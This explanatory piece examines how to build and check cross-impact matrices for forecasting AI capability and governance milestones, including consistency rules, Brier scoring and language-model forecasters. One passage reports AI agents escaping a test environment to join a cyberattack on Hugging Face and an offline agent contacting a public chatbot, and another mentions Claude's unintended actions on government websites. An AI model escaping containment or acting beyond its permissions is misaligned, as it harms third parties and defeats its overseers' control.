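The Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between June 16 and July 7, 2026, it asked them to assume either slow or rapid AI progress by 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the median expert's answers:

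| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| **Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050** | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| **US life expectancy in 2100** | 85 years | 95 years |

The median expert also expected advanced economies to grow by 5 percent in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2 percent a year over the past two decades. Yet forecasters expected life satisfaction to barely change at either speed of progress.

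This is like one row of a cross-impact matrix, with AI progress as the event that experts assume. It doesn't show how the outcomes relate to one another. For example, faster growth might itself reduce deaths from disease by paying for better health systems, but the forecasts can't show how much of the decline the experts attribute to growth.

Even within one row, the published medians are hard to check for consistency. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median respondent in each group expected annual growth of 2.5 percent, while experts who assumed rapid progress expected about 4 percent. If one person gave average growth for every possible speed of AI progress, their overall forecast would have to be a weighted average of those figures. A panel's medians don't have to follow this rule, so the analyst needs the individual answers.

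In an earlier LEAP survey that year, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, participants forecast the probability of a catastrophe from any source that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population, and the probability of such a catastrophe directly caused by AI. The second event is a case of the first, so anyone who gives it a higher probability is inconsistent. Participants also forecast when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. To put that restriction and an AI catastrophe into a matrix, the panel would have to set one deadline for both and estimate how likely each is if the other happens.

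## Why are AI capability and governance milestones hard to relate to one another?

Even if a panel set one deadline for every milestone and answered every conditional question, its answers would still be easy to misread, because AI milestones often share causes, overlap in meaning and affect each other in both directions.

### Shared causes

Suppose AI progress until 2030 is equally likely to be fast or slow. Milestones A and B each have a probability of 0.80 if progress is fast and 0.20 if it is slow, and neither affects the other. Out of 100 futures, both milestones happen in 32 of the 50 fast ones (50 × 0.80 × 0.80) and 2 of the 50 slow ones (50 × 0.20 × 0.20), or 34 in total. Each milestone has an overall probability of 0.50, so it happens in 50 futures, and P(A|B) is 34/50, or 0.68.

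Learning that B has happened should raise the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.68, because B is a sign that progress is fast, and learning that B has not happened by the deadline should lower it to 0.32. But if a government prevents B, the probability of A stays at 0.50, because preventing B doesn't change the pace of progress.

Image recognition, translation and speech recognition all improved unexpectedly fast, and Cremer and Whittlestone suggest that shared techniques, such as neural networks with many layers, laid the foundation for all three. An early matrix should therefore have given each advance a higher probability if the others occurred, even though a ban on machine translation would probably have done little to slow speech recognition.

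Capability and governance milestones can share a cause. Fast AI progress makes self-running research (R) more likely, and it also worries officials, which could make the treaty (T) more likely. R and T would then tend to happen together even if the officials never heard about R.

The effect grows with the number of milestones. If ten independent milestones each have a probability of 0.50, the chance that all ten happen is about 0.1 percent. If all ten depend on the pace of progress as A and B do, it is about 5.4 percent. An analyst who ignored the common cause would underestimate the chance of all ten happening by a factor of more than 50.

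A partial remedy is to add the pace of progress, defined measurably, to the event set and ask how likely each milestone is if progress is fast. In the example, the pairwise probabilities alone then imply that P(A|B) is between 0.75 and 0.85 if progress is fast, close to the 0.80 for A without knowing whether B happens. If progress is slow, they imply only that P(A|B) is between 0 and 0.40. So the analyst should still ask the expert whether learning that B happened would change their estimate of A if they already knew the pace of progress. If not, the analyst can treat the two milestones as independent once the pace is known. But investment and the supply of chips are also common causes, and adding each one makes the matrix longer.

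### Overlapping definitions

Sometimes one milestone includes another by definition. If A can't happen without B, then P(B|A) is 1 and P(A) can't be higher than P(B).

The usual checks don't detect violations of this rule, because the calculation doesn't use the events' definitions. Suppose an expert puts A at 0.30 and B at 0.25, with P(B|A) at 0.80 and P(A|B) at 0.96. P(A) × P(B|A) and P(B) × P(A|B) both equal 0.24, and both conditional probabilities are within their limits. Yet the numbers are impossible if A, by definition, can't happen without B. To catch this, the analyst has to set the probability of any scenario with A but not B to zero in the program.

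It can be hard to tell whether one milestone really includes another. The forecasting website Metaculus has two questions about when general AI will arrive, and *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* lists the criteria for both:

| "Weakly general" AI | General AI |
|---|---|
| Passes a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person | Passes a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose it |
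| Scores 90 percent on a test of interpreting ambiguous sentences | Averages 90 percent on questions from many fields, with at least 75 percent in each |
| Matches the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section | Solves 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems |
| Learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from under 100 hours of play | Assembles a complicated model car from written instructions |

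The criteria for general AI don't include the Atari game required for weakly general AI, even though the second milestone sounds as if it includes the first. A system could therefore qualify as general AI without being able to learn the game, or without anyone testing it. The probability of weakly general AI given general AI is close to 1, but fixing it at exactly 1 would rule out these cases.

More recent definitions have the same problem. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses two milestones from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group. The first is an AI that matches the best human AI researchers and fully automates their work. The second is an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. AI research is white-collar work, so the second milestone should include the first, unless research is one of the exceptions that "nearly" allows.

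R has a different problem, which is that automation is gradual. Lifland quotes a complaint by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people treat AI's role in building better AI as all or nothing. Companies have used AI for years to write routine code for their own research, while at the other extreme a model might build its successor without any human involvement. Two experts who set the threshold for R at different points in this range are giving probabilities for different events, so averaging their answers makes little sense.

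A governance milestone can also include a capability. For example, "A government blocks the release of a model that can run AI research by itself" can't happen until such a model exists. If the capability has an initial probability of 0.60, conditioning on the block raises it to 1, and a careless reader might conclude that blocking models helps to create them. A law that gives the government the power to block models, which Amodei supports, would be a better milestone because legislators could pass it whatever the models can do.

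### Overlapping deadlines

The Metaculus forecasts also show how dates can cause confusion. When the post appeared, the typical forecast was April 2026 for weakly general AI and January 2031 for general AI, a gap of about 57 months. But the forecast on a separate question about the length of the gap was only about 26 months.

Different people may have answered the questions, and the post's author couldn't tell which definition of weak AI the third one used. But as a reader pointed out in reply, the forecasts could differ even if the same consistent people had answered all three, because medians don't subtract. Imagine three equally likely futures:

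| | Weak AI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Future 1** | 2026 | 2034 | 8 years |
| **Future 2** | 2028 | 2029 | 1 year |
| **Future 3** | 2032 | 2033 | 1 year |
| **Median** | 2028 | 2033 | **1 year** |

The median dates are five years apart, but the median gap between the events is one year. A cross-impact matrix avoids this problem because experts give the probability of each event by a deadline instead of a median date.

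However, two deadlines for the same event overlap, because if R happens by the end of 2028, it has also happened by the end of 2030. Suppose the expert gives these two events probabilities of 0.25 and 0.60. The second is certain given the first, and the first has a probability of 0.25/0.60, or about 0.42, given the second. The analyst can calculate both answers, so asking the expert for them only creates chances for error. Alternatively, the analyst can use a single event with the date as part of its outcome, as described earlier.

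### Influence in both directions

Incidents lead to rules that are supposed to prevent more incidents. OpenAI went through this cycle twice in 2026. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that in July, AI agents OpenAI was testing broke out of their closed test environment, and hundreds of them joined a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and improved its security. On September 20, another agent that was supposed to be offline managed to send queries to a public chatbot, so OpenAI paused again. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says the second pause lasted from September 20 to October 1. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reported that training then resumed without access to the live internet.

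The courts may produce further rules. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had developed AI without adequate safeguards (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). The Los Angeles Times reported that the state called the July attack a foreseeable result.

A matrix for 2026 with the events "an OpenAI agent escapes" and "OpenAI pauses training" would record a yes for both, but it would not show that the first pause came after one escape and before another.

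A matrix can make an effective safety rule look harmful. In an invented example with 100 futures for a single year, an incident happens in the first half of the year in 50 of them. At midyear, a company adopts a safety rule in 40 of those 50 futures and in 10 of the other 50. The rule cuts the chance of an incident in the second half from 0.60 to 0.20.

| | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
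| **Futures** | 50 | 50 |
| **Incident in the first half** | 40 | 10 |
| **Incident in the second half only** | 2 | 24 |
| **Any incident during the year** | **42** | **34** |

Over the whole year, the chance of an incident is 0.84 with the rule and 0.68 without it, even though the rule prevents two thirds of the incidents it could prevent. The chance is higher with the rule because the company usually adopts it in response to something that has already gone wrong.

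Capabilities affect the rules as well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down in August: the attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. An expert who attributed the whole slowdown to the attack would overestimate how much incidents matter.

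More capable models could also make stricter rules practical. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. But in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately control the pace of AI development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build these tools. If a treaty depends on them, the event set should include their development as a separate milestone.

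To represent a cycle, an analyst can divide the future into short periods and let events in one period affect only later ones. With three events in each of four years, there are 12 yes-or-no outcomes and 4,096 scenarios, far too many to ask an expert about individually. But if each year's events depend only on what happened the year before, and in the same way every year, the expert has to answer only 24 questions, one for each of the three events under each of the eight combinations of the previous year's outcomes. Yearly periods would be too long to capture OpenAI's cycle, because its two pauses were less than three months apart.

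### How much do rules slow capabilities?

Safety measures can raise costs and delay research. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" to its research from new security standards, and it put its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on hold. Monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. None of this shows how much later a capability will arrive.

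Anthropic recently postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project has used a computer model of AI progress to estimate the effect of such a delay. According to Lifland, the model's median estimate is that a six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

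Lifland also estimated the effect of making companies wait before using a new model in their own AI research. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is trying 14:

| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| **14 days** | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| **60 to 90 days** | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

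These are medians from wide distributions, and they assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) found similar delays for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), with the shorter wait delaying it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They explain that research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. But they also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not independent confirmation.

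An analyst can convert a delay into a change in probability. Suppose the expert's 0.60 for R is spread evenly over the 48 months from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030, or 1.25 percentage points a month. A three-day delay would then lower the probability of R by about 0.1 points, and a two-month delay by 2.5 points, to 0.575. Rounding an answer to the nearest 0.05 can also change it by up to 2.5 points.

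The result describes an intervention, so it belongs in a causal matrix. An announced delay might instead be evidence that automated research is close, since a company may slow down because it believes this. The treaty could also have a much larger effect than a company's waiting period. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040.

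The possibility of such large delays makes it important to know what a timeline assumes. Some published forecasts are for development that goes as fast as is technically feasible. They are already conditional on there being no treaty, long pause or other serious slowdown, so an expert shouldn't copy them into the matrix as initial probabilities. Suppose one of these forecasts gives R a probability of 0.75 by the end of 2030. If the expert thinks a serious slowdown has a probability of 0.30, and that R would then have a probability of 0.25, the initial probability should be

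0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.60

An expert who entered 0.75 would leave out the effect of governance. If they then lowered R in another cell to account for the treaty, the matrix would contain two different assumptions about what governments will do.

### Thin evidence

No government has had to respond to a $10 billion disaster caused by AI. The incidents of 2026 were smaller, and they don't clearly support a high or a low value for P(T|D), the probability of a treaty after such a disaster. IANS reports that unintended actions by Anthropic's Claude model, some involving US government websites, led to a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems. That suggests governments react to incidents, but issuing a security directive is much easier than reaching a binding agreement with China.

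The expert's revised answer of 0.35 therefore looks more precise than the evidence allows. Suppose the expert gives a range of 0.30 to 0.50 instead. A disaster happens in 40 out of 100 futures, so a disaster and a treaty now happen together in 12 to 20 of them. P(D|T) depends on the same count, so it also becomes a range, from 0.60 to 1.

The analyst can then work out a range for the probability of a treaty if both R and D happen. A treaty happens in 20 futures, and the revised matrix has R in 12 of them, so 8 have a treaty without R. If D and T happen together in 12 futures, at most 8 of those can be without R, so at least 4 must include it. R and D happen together in 30 futures, so the probability of a treaty in those futures is at least 4/30, or 0.13. It is at most 12/30, or 0.40, because R and T happen together in only 12 futures.

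| If P(T\|D) is | P(T\|R and D) is between |
|---|---|
| **0.30** | 0.13 and 0.40 |
| **0.35** | 0.20 and 0.40 |
| **0.40** | 0.27 and 0.40 |
| **0.50** | 0.40 exactly |

If P(T|D) is between 0.30 and 0.50, P(T|R and D) can be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.40. The exact answer of 0.35 for P(T|D) gave 0.20 to 0.40, so using a range lowers the minimum but leaves the maximum unchanged.

This shows where more research would help. Better evidence about diplomacy after disasters could raise the minimum, but it could lower the maximum only by showing that D and T coincide in fewer than 12 futures, which the expert's range rules out. The maximum comes from the expert's judgment about R and T, which is also shaky because it assumes that two effects of unknown size cancel out. If P(T|R) could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25, the chance of a treaty after both R and D could range from 0.07 to 0.50.

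Ranges are easy to add to the full test, as in the method of Salo and colleagues, because each equation becomes a pair of inequalities. The resulting ranges can be too wide to be useful, as some were in Lyly's trial with students. But a range of 0.13 to 0.40 would be enough for a diplomat who would draft a treaty in advance if the chance of needing it were above 0.10.

### Updating the matrix after an event

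AI can change faster than an expert panel can work. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, but leading AI models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent, according to foundation results quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). A cross-impact study that takes several months could be out of date by the time it is published.

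The same result shows why the wording of an event matters. Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one. If the event had been "an AI model scores at least 95 percent on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026", forecasters could have disagreed about whether it had happened.

Once an event clearly has happened, the analyst can update the rest by crossing out every scenario without it and rescaling the others so that they sum to 1. Suppose R happens. The probability tree in the earlier example, which fits the revised matrix, gives these results:

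| Scenario | Before | After R happens |
|---|---|---|
| **R, D and T** | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| **R and D only** | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| **R and T only** | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| **R only** | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| **All scenarios without R** | 0.40 | 0 |

Each remaining probability is the old one divided by 0.60, the initial probability of R. D now has a probability of 0.15 + 0.35 = 0.50 and T has 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. The chance of a treaty given a disaster is 0.15/0.50, or 0.30, and the chance of a disaster given a treaty is 0.15/0.20, or 0.75. These four numbers make up a new matrix for the two events still undecided.

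The old matrix contained only the first two, in the row for R. Without the tree, the analyst would know only that the new P(T|D) is between 0.20 and 0.40 and that the new P(D|T) is between 0.50 and 1. So a matrix of pairs gives the new initial probabilities after one event, but not the new conditional probabilities. An analyst who expects to update the matrix will need to keep a full joint distribution or plan to ask the experts again.

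Asking the experts again is still worthwhile. The 0.50 for a disaster was an average over futures in which R happens at any time before the end of 2030. If R happens early in 2027, almost four years remain for a disaster to follow, so its probability should probably be higher. The experts will also know details that the matrix couldn't include, such as which laboratory automated its research and whether it keeps those systems offline.

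An event outside the matrix, such as a jump in a test score, can also be informative because it may be evidence that progress is fast. Suppose the experts judge such a jump four times as likely under fast progress as under slow progress. In the example of A and B, observing the jump raises the probability of fast progress from 0.50 to 0.80 and the probability of each milestone from 0.50 to 0.68. The analyst can update both milestones with one question because the experts have already said how each depends on the pace of progress.

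The probabilities in a matrix should also change when none of its events occur. If the expert's 0.60 for R is spread evenly over four years, half of it, 0.30, falls in 2027 and 2028. If those two years pass without R, the remaining 0.30 has to be divided by 0.70, the probability that R would not occur in those years, so the probability of R falls to 0.43. A matrix that still shows 0.60 would then be wrong.

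## Does consistency make forecasts more accurate, in people and in language models?

For any inconsistent set of forecasts, there is a consistent set that will score better whatever happens. But the guaranteed gain can be tiny, and it doesn't extend to every number in a cross-impact matrix. Only experiments can show whether consistent forecasts from people and AI models also contain more information about the future.

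### A better score whatever happens

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.20 scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does.

The AI expert's original answers put the probability of a disaster and a treaty together at 0.24, and the probability of a treaty at only 0.20. Suppose an analyst moves both numbers to 0.22, the nearest consistent values:

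| | Score for 0.24 and 0.20 | Score for 0.22 and 0.22 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Disaster and treaty** | 0.76² + 0.80² = 1.2176 | 0.78² + 0.78² = 1.2168 | 0.0008 |
| **Treaty, no disaster** | 0.24² + 0.80² = 0.6976 | 0.22² + 0.78² = 0.6568 | 0.0408 |
| **No treaty** | 0.24² + 0.20² = 0.0976 | 0.22² + 0.22² = 0.0968 | 0.0008 |

The new forecasts win in all three cases, but in two of them by less than 1 percent of the score.

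The two forecasts can be treated as the coordinates of a point, with the probability of "D and T" first and that of T second. The three possible outcomes are the points (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the consistent forecasts fill the triangle between them. The total Brier score is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner for the outcome that occurs. The expert's point lies outside the triangle, so moving it to the nearest point of the triangle brings it closer to every corner. Whichever outcome occurs, the score improves by at least the square of the distance moved, here 0.02² + 0.02² = 0.0008.

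De Finetti proved this for squared errors. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved it for every continuous scoring rule that is "proper", meaning that people expect their best score when they report exactly what they believe. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, showed that a condition weaker than continuity is enough. Absolute error, the size of the difference between forecast and outcome, is not proper, because someone who thinks an event is 60 percent likely can expect a smaller absolute error by claiming 65 percent.

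### What the guarantee leaves out

Many consistent forecasts are worse than the expert's inconsistent ones. Someone who gives 0.90 to both "D and T" and T is consistent, but scores 1.62 if there is no treaty, against the expert's 0.0976. Even a sensible-looking repair can worsen the score. If the analyst keeps the 0.24 and raises T to match it, the score with no treaty rises to 0.1152. Predd and colleagues also proved that no rival forecast beats a consistent one in every outcome, so the theorem gives no basis for choosing between two consistent experts who disagree.

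The guarantee also applies only to the total score. If there is no treaty, moving T from 0.20 to 0.22 worsens that forecast's score from 0.04 to 0.0484, and the better score for "D and T" offsets the loss. A diplomat who cares only about the treaty may therefore end up with a less accurate forecast.

Conditional probabilities are harder to score, because the analyst can score a forecast of the treaty given a disaster only if a disaster happens. If 2030 ends without R, D or T, the analyst can never score six of the expert's nine answers. The analyst could score joint probabilities instead, since "D and T" always turns out true or false, but a better joint forecast doesn't necessarily mean a better conditional one.

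The least-squares repair of the AI example replaced the products 0.24 and 0.14, two estimates of the probability that both D and T happen, with 0.19. If we treat the products as two forecasts of the same event, this change improves their total score by 0.005 whether or not it happens. But the repair also raised P(D|T) from 0.70 to 0.95. If the governments sign a treaty without any disaster, the 0.95 will score 0.90, which is worse than the 0.49 that the expert's own 0.70 would have scored.

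### Do consistent people know more?

Few people give consistent probabilities without help. In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues asked college students for the chances of simple and complex weather events. None of the students gave consistent probabilities, although a computer could find consistent ones close to their answers.

If the most consistent forecasters also know the most, an analyst could give their answers more weight. Collins, Mandel and colleagues report in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* that early studies found no reliable link between consistency and accuracy. They object that those studies had too few participants and measured consistency and accuracy differently. Errors in opposite directions added up in the accuracy score but canceled out in the consistency score. Later studies did find a link. For example, superforecasters do better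 than other forecasters on tests of logical consistency.

Two later studies added such weights to the method in Osherson and Vardi's *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance* (2006), which adjusts a whole panel's answers by least squares. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008) covered panels whose members contradict themselves or skip questions, and Collins and colleagues report that giving consistent judges more weight improved the group's forecasts about sports and the economy. In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, Wang, Kulkarni and Poor (2011) ran a much larger test, with nearly half a million estimates by about 16,000 people on events related to the 2008 US presidential election. Weighting people by their likely credibility gave significantly more accurate results than weighting everyone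 equally, and because both methods produced consistent forecasts, the gain came from the weights.

Karvetski and colleagues tested the idea on factual statements in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013). They gave 58 psychology students four related statements on each of 60 topics. For one topic, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that either Armstrong or Aldrin was.

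Suppose students are asked for the probability that Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. A student who knows the answer gives 1, 0 and 1, which is consistent. Another student guesses 0.60, 0.50 and 0.80. These guesses are inconsistent because only one man can have been first, so the first two numbers should add up to the third. The nearest consistent answers are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.90, at a distance of 0.17 from the guesses. Under one of the formulas that Collins and colleagues compared, set to a medium strength, the guesser would get about 0.18 times the weight of the student who knew.

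Collins and colleagues reanalyzed these data and found that weighting cut the average error by up to 21 percent compared with equal weights. Half of the students had seen related statements one after another, and the rest had seen a statement from every other topic in between. Weighting worked much better in the second group. Collins and colleagues suggest that someone who knows the facts stays consistent without trying, while someone who is guessing has to remember earlier guesses. When the statements appear together, a guesser can make the guesses add up by simple arithmetic.

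The 21 percent reduction in absolute error probably overstates the improvement. Strong weights often favored people who were both consistent and certain, and absolute error rewards certainty more than a proper scoring rule would. Consistency on other topics helped only a little when the related statements were far apart and hardly at all when they were together, so an analyst can't use one short test to decide whose forecasts to trust on every topic.

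Collins and colleagues also tested conditional probabilities, using data from 2,858 people who answered questions about an imaginary island with two species of turtle. Participants learned, for instance, how common each species was and how often each carried a certain gene, then estimated how common the gene was overall and how likely a turtle with the gene was to belong to one species. Giving more weight to consistent people again beat a plain average, although very strong weights did worse in large groups. But anyone who reasoned consistently was also right, because the correct answers followed from the numbers participants were given, and an expert on treaties doesn't have correct probabilities to start from.

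Salo and colleagues recommend software that prevents contradictions during the interview, but this also removes the differences in consistency that could have shown which experts knew more. An analyst could collect a first round of answers without the software, keeping related questions well apart, and turn on the checks only for the second round.

### Has anyone tested cross-impact analysis itself?

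In 2023, *Risk assessment at AGI companies* reported theoretical arguments that cross-impact analysis is accurate, but found no empirical studies of its accuracy. The review found only one study of the long-term accuracy of the Delphi technique, an older, related method. That study covered a 30-year exercise on the mental health profession in the United States. Participants correctly predicted whether 14 of 18 scenarios would occur, but this result is hard to interpret without knowing how many a simple guess would have got right.

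The experiments on consistency apply only partly to cross-impact matrices. They covered elections, sports, trivia and turtles, and mostly used logically related statements, such as "Armstrong" and "Armstrong or Aldrin". Most answers in a cross-impact matrix concern how much one event changes the chance of another, which logic alone can't settle.

A direct test would be simple to design. A panel could fill in a matrix of events with deadlines a few months away, and the analyst could later compare the scores of the original and repaired answers. The panel could also estimate each event's probability both if another event happens and if it doesn't. The analyst could then calculate the event's overall probability from these estimates and compare it with the one the panel gave directly. This would help to answer whether breaking a judgment into conditional parts makes it more accurate, a question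 Gordon left open in 1994. The obstacle is the number of answers needed, and language models might help with that.

### Checking language models

A language model can answer thousands of questions, each in a separate conversation, so it can't make its answers add up by looking back at them. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used this to test models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. Their questions came from forecasting websites and news articles, and concerned events after the models' training data ended. They combined these into groups of related questions and checked ten rules. Three of the rules involve conditional probabilities:

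- **Product:** P(A) × P(B|A) = P(A and B).
- **Chain:** P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B) = P(A, B and C).
- **Average:** P(A) = P(B) × P(A|B) + P(not B) × P(A|not B).

The product rule differs slightly from the product check, because the model also gives a direct answer for "A and B".

Paleka and colleagues measured each contradiction by the profit that a trader could be sure of making against the model's probabilities. This is a Dutch book with one change: prices move as the trader bets, which keeps the profit finite. If the product is p and the direct answer is q, the profit is

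−2 ln(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)))

A score of 0.01 or more counted as a failure. A trader could make about that much from a model that gave an event a probability of 0.50 and its opposite 0.60.

We can apply this measure to the AI expert by treating one of the two products for each pair as the direct answer. D and T, with products of 0.24 and 0.14, give a profit of 0.017 and fail. R and D give 0.0005 and R and T give 0.006, so both pass. The measure therefore does not detect that the expert's two answers for R and T point in opposite directions.

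The models contradicted themselves often. o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of its time, broke the product rule by more than the threshold in 41 percent of the groups from forecasting websites and 66 percent of those from news articles. Those scores are history now, but the relationship between consistency and accuracy is still of interest. This table gives the correlation between a model's average inconsistency and its Brier score. A positive number means that more consistent models forecast better:

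| Rule | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Product** | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| **Chain** | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| **Average** | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| **An event and its opposite sum to 1** | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| **All ten rules** | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The product and chain rules stand out, perhaps because they are harder to satisfy without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model answering 0.50 to every question obeys the average rule and the rule about opposites. But it breaks the product rule, because 0.50 × 0.50 is 0.25, not 0.50.

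However, these correlations rest on only 14 forecasters for the website questions and 12 for the news questions, and several were the same model with different instructions. Models that are better at one task also tend to be better at others. The models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38. The product rule predicted Brier scores better than the exam did on both sets of questions, but with so few forecasters the advantage is uncertain.

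### Forcing a model to be consistent

Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve a small model, GPT-4o mini, by making it more consistent. For each question, their program also asked the model one or more related questions, such as the opposite or a rewording, and adjusted the answers to fit together. It could repeat the process up to four times. These are the results on the news questions after four rounds:

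| Rule enforced | Failures of that rule | Failures of the product rule | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | – | 88% | 0.185 |
| **Opposites** | 43% → 9% | 96% | 0.201 |
| **Rewordings** | 27% → 3% | 95% | 0.175 |
| **Average** | 27% → 20% | 87% | 0.173 |

The model became more consistent on whichever rule the program enforced, but not reliably on the others. Accuracy improved slightly in two cases and got worse in the third, where the program enforced the rules for both opposites and rewordings and the Brier score rose to 0.202. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method did not reliably improve forecasts.

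This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees a better total score for a question and its opposite, because the table shows scores for only the original question. If a model forecasts less accurately when a question contains "not", combining the two answers can make the forecast for the original question worse.

Developers could instead train a model to pass the checks. Paleka and colleagues warn that it might then learn to be consistent without becoming more accurate, so consistency would no longer be a sign of knowledge. They also released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. In one, a forecaster gives three probabilities: that the United States passes a law on the ethical use of AI in energy management, that Canada adopts a national AI policy, and that both happen. Once the questions resolve, researchers can compare consistency with accuracy on governance milestones.

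### A panel played by one model

Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, replaced the experts with one model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview. They had it simulate a discussion of Germany's energy transition up to 2050 among five specialists, who covered policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the wider European context. They instructed the specialists to challenge one another and not to agree too quickly, but required them to settle on one answer for each item.

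The simulated panel chose 15 factors with three possible states each. It then scored how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, from −3 to 3, and gave its confidence in each score. There were 1,890 scores, because there are 210 ordered pairs of factors and nine combinations of states per pair. A human panel that spent a minute on each score would need more than 31 hours. The scores were used in a cross-impact balance analysis, so they are ratings of influence, not conditional probabilities.

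Ross and Ross call their validation standard a "Glass Box". They kept more than 250,000 words of transcripts so that readers can trace the reasons for every score. They also randomly changed the matrix to see which scenarios stayed stable. Both steps are useful, and few human panels leave such a full record. But a transcript can contain a persuasive reason for a wrong score, and random changes can't reveal a mistake that affects the whole matrix, such as too much optimism about new technology. Ross and Ross do not report a comparison with human experts or real outcomes, so their study shows that a model can fill in a large matrix but doesn't show whether that matrix is accurate.

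### Are cheap answers good enough?

AI forecasters have improved much since the models Paleka and colleagues tested. By July 2026, the best AI and human forecasters were too close in performance to tell which were better, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In a recent Metaculus tournament, people took the first two places and an AI system came third. The blog's author paid $8 for an AI forecast on whether respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes and cited 212 sources.

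At that price, the 100 answers in a ten-event matrix would cost $800, and the 1,023 answers in a full probability tree for the same events about $8,200. The system could work on many questions at once, and boredom wouldn't affect its answers. An analyst could also ask every question in several ways, for example once with the treaty as evidence and once with the treaty as an intervention, to see whether the answers differ. So the workload is no longer a good reason to leave out conditional questions or groups of three events.

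It is less clear how far to trust the answers. AI forecasters have earned their reputation mainly on events that resolve soon, such as elections, whereas a matrix of AI milestones covers unusual events years away. Astral Codex Ten's author asked two systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centers. They gave it probabilities of 1 and 2.2 percent, though this treaty is much more specific than T in the example. The author, who supports such a treaty, was shaken but unconvinced, and thought the systems were probably not reliable on this kind of question.

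The agreement between the two systems is weaker evidence than it seems. AI forecasters are usually built on a few leading models, which were trained on much of the same text and can search the same web. If that material is misleading about treaties, they may all make the same mistake. The five specialists in Ross and Ross's panel have even more in common, because they are copies of a single model.

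Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose n copies make errors of the same typical size, with no general tendency to guess too high or too low, and the correlation between any two copies' errors is r. The average of their answers then has an expected squared error of

r + (1 − r)/n

times that of a single copy. If r is 0.80, five copies reduce the squared error to 0.84 of the original. A thousand copies reduce it only to 0.80, so they are worth about as much as 1.25 independent forecasters. An analyst who counted them as a thousand experts would be far too confident.

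Disagreement between copies is more useful. If the same model gives P(T|D) as 0.20 in one conversation and 0.60 in another, either the question is ambiguous or the model has no firm basis for an answer. The analyst can use AI systems to fill in a large matrix, look for cells where the copies disagree or the full test fails, and take those questions to human experts. Some cells where all the copies agree should go to the experts too, because a mistake that every copy makes won't cause a disagreement.
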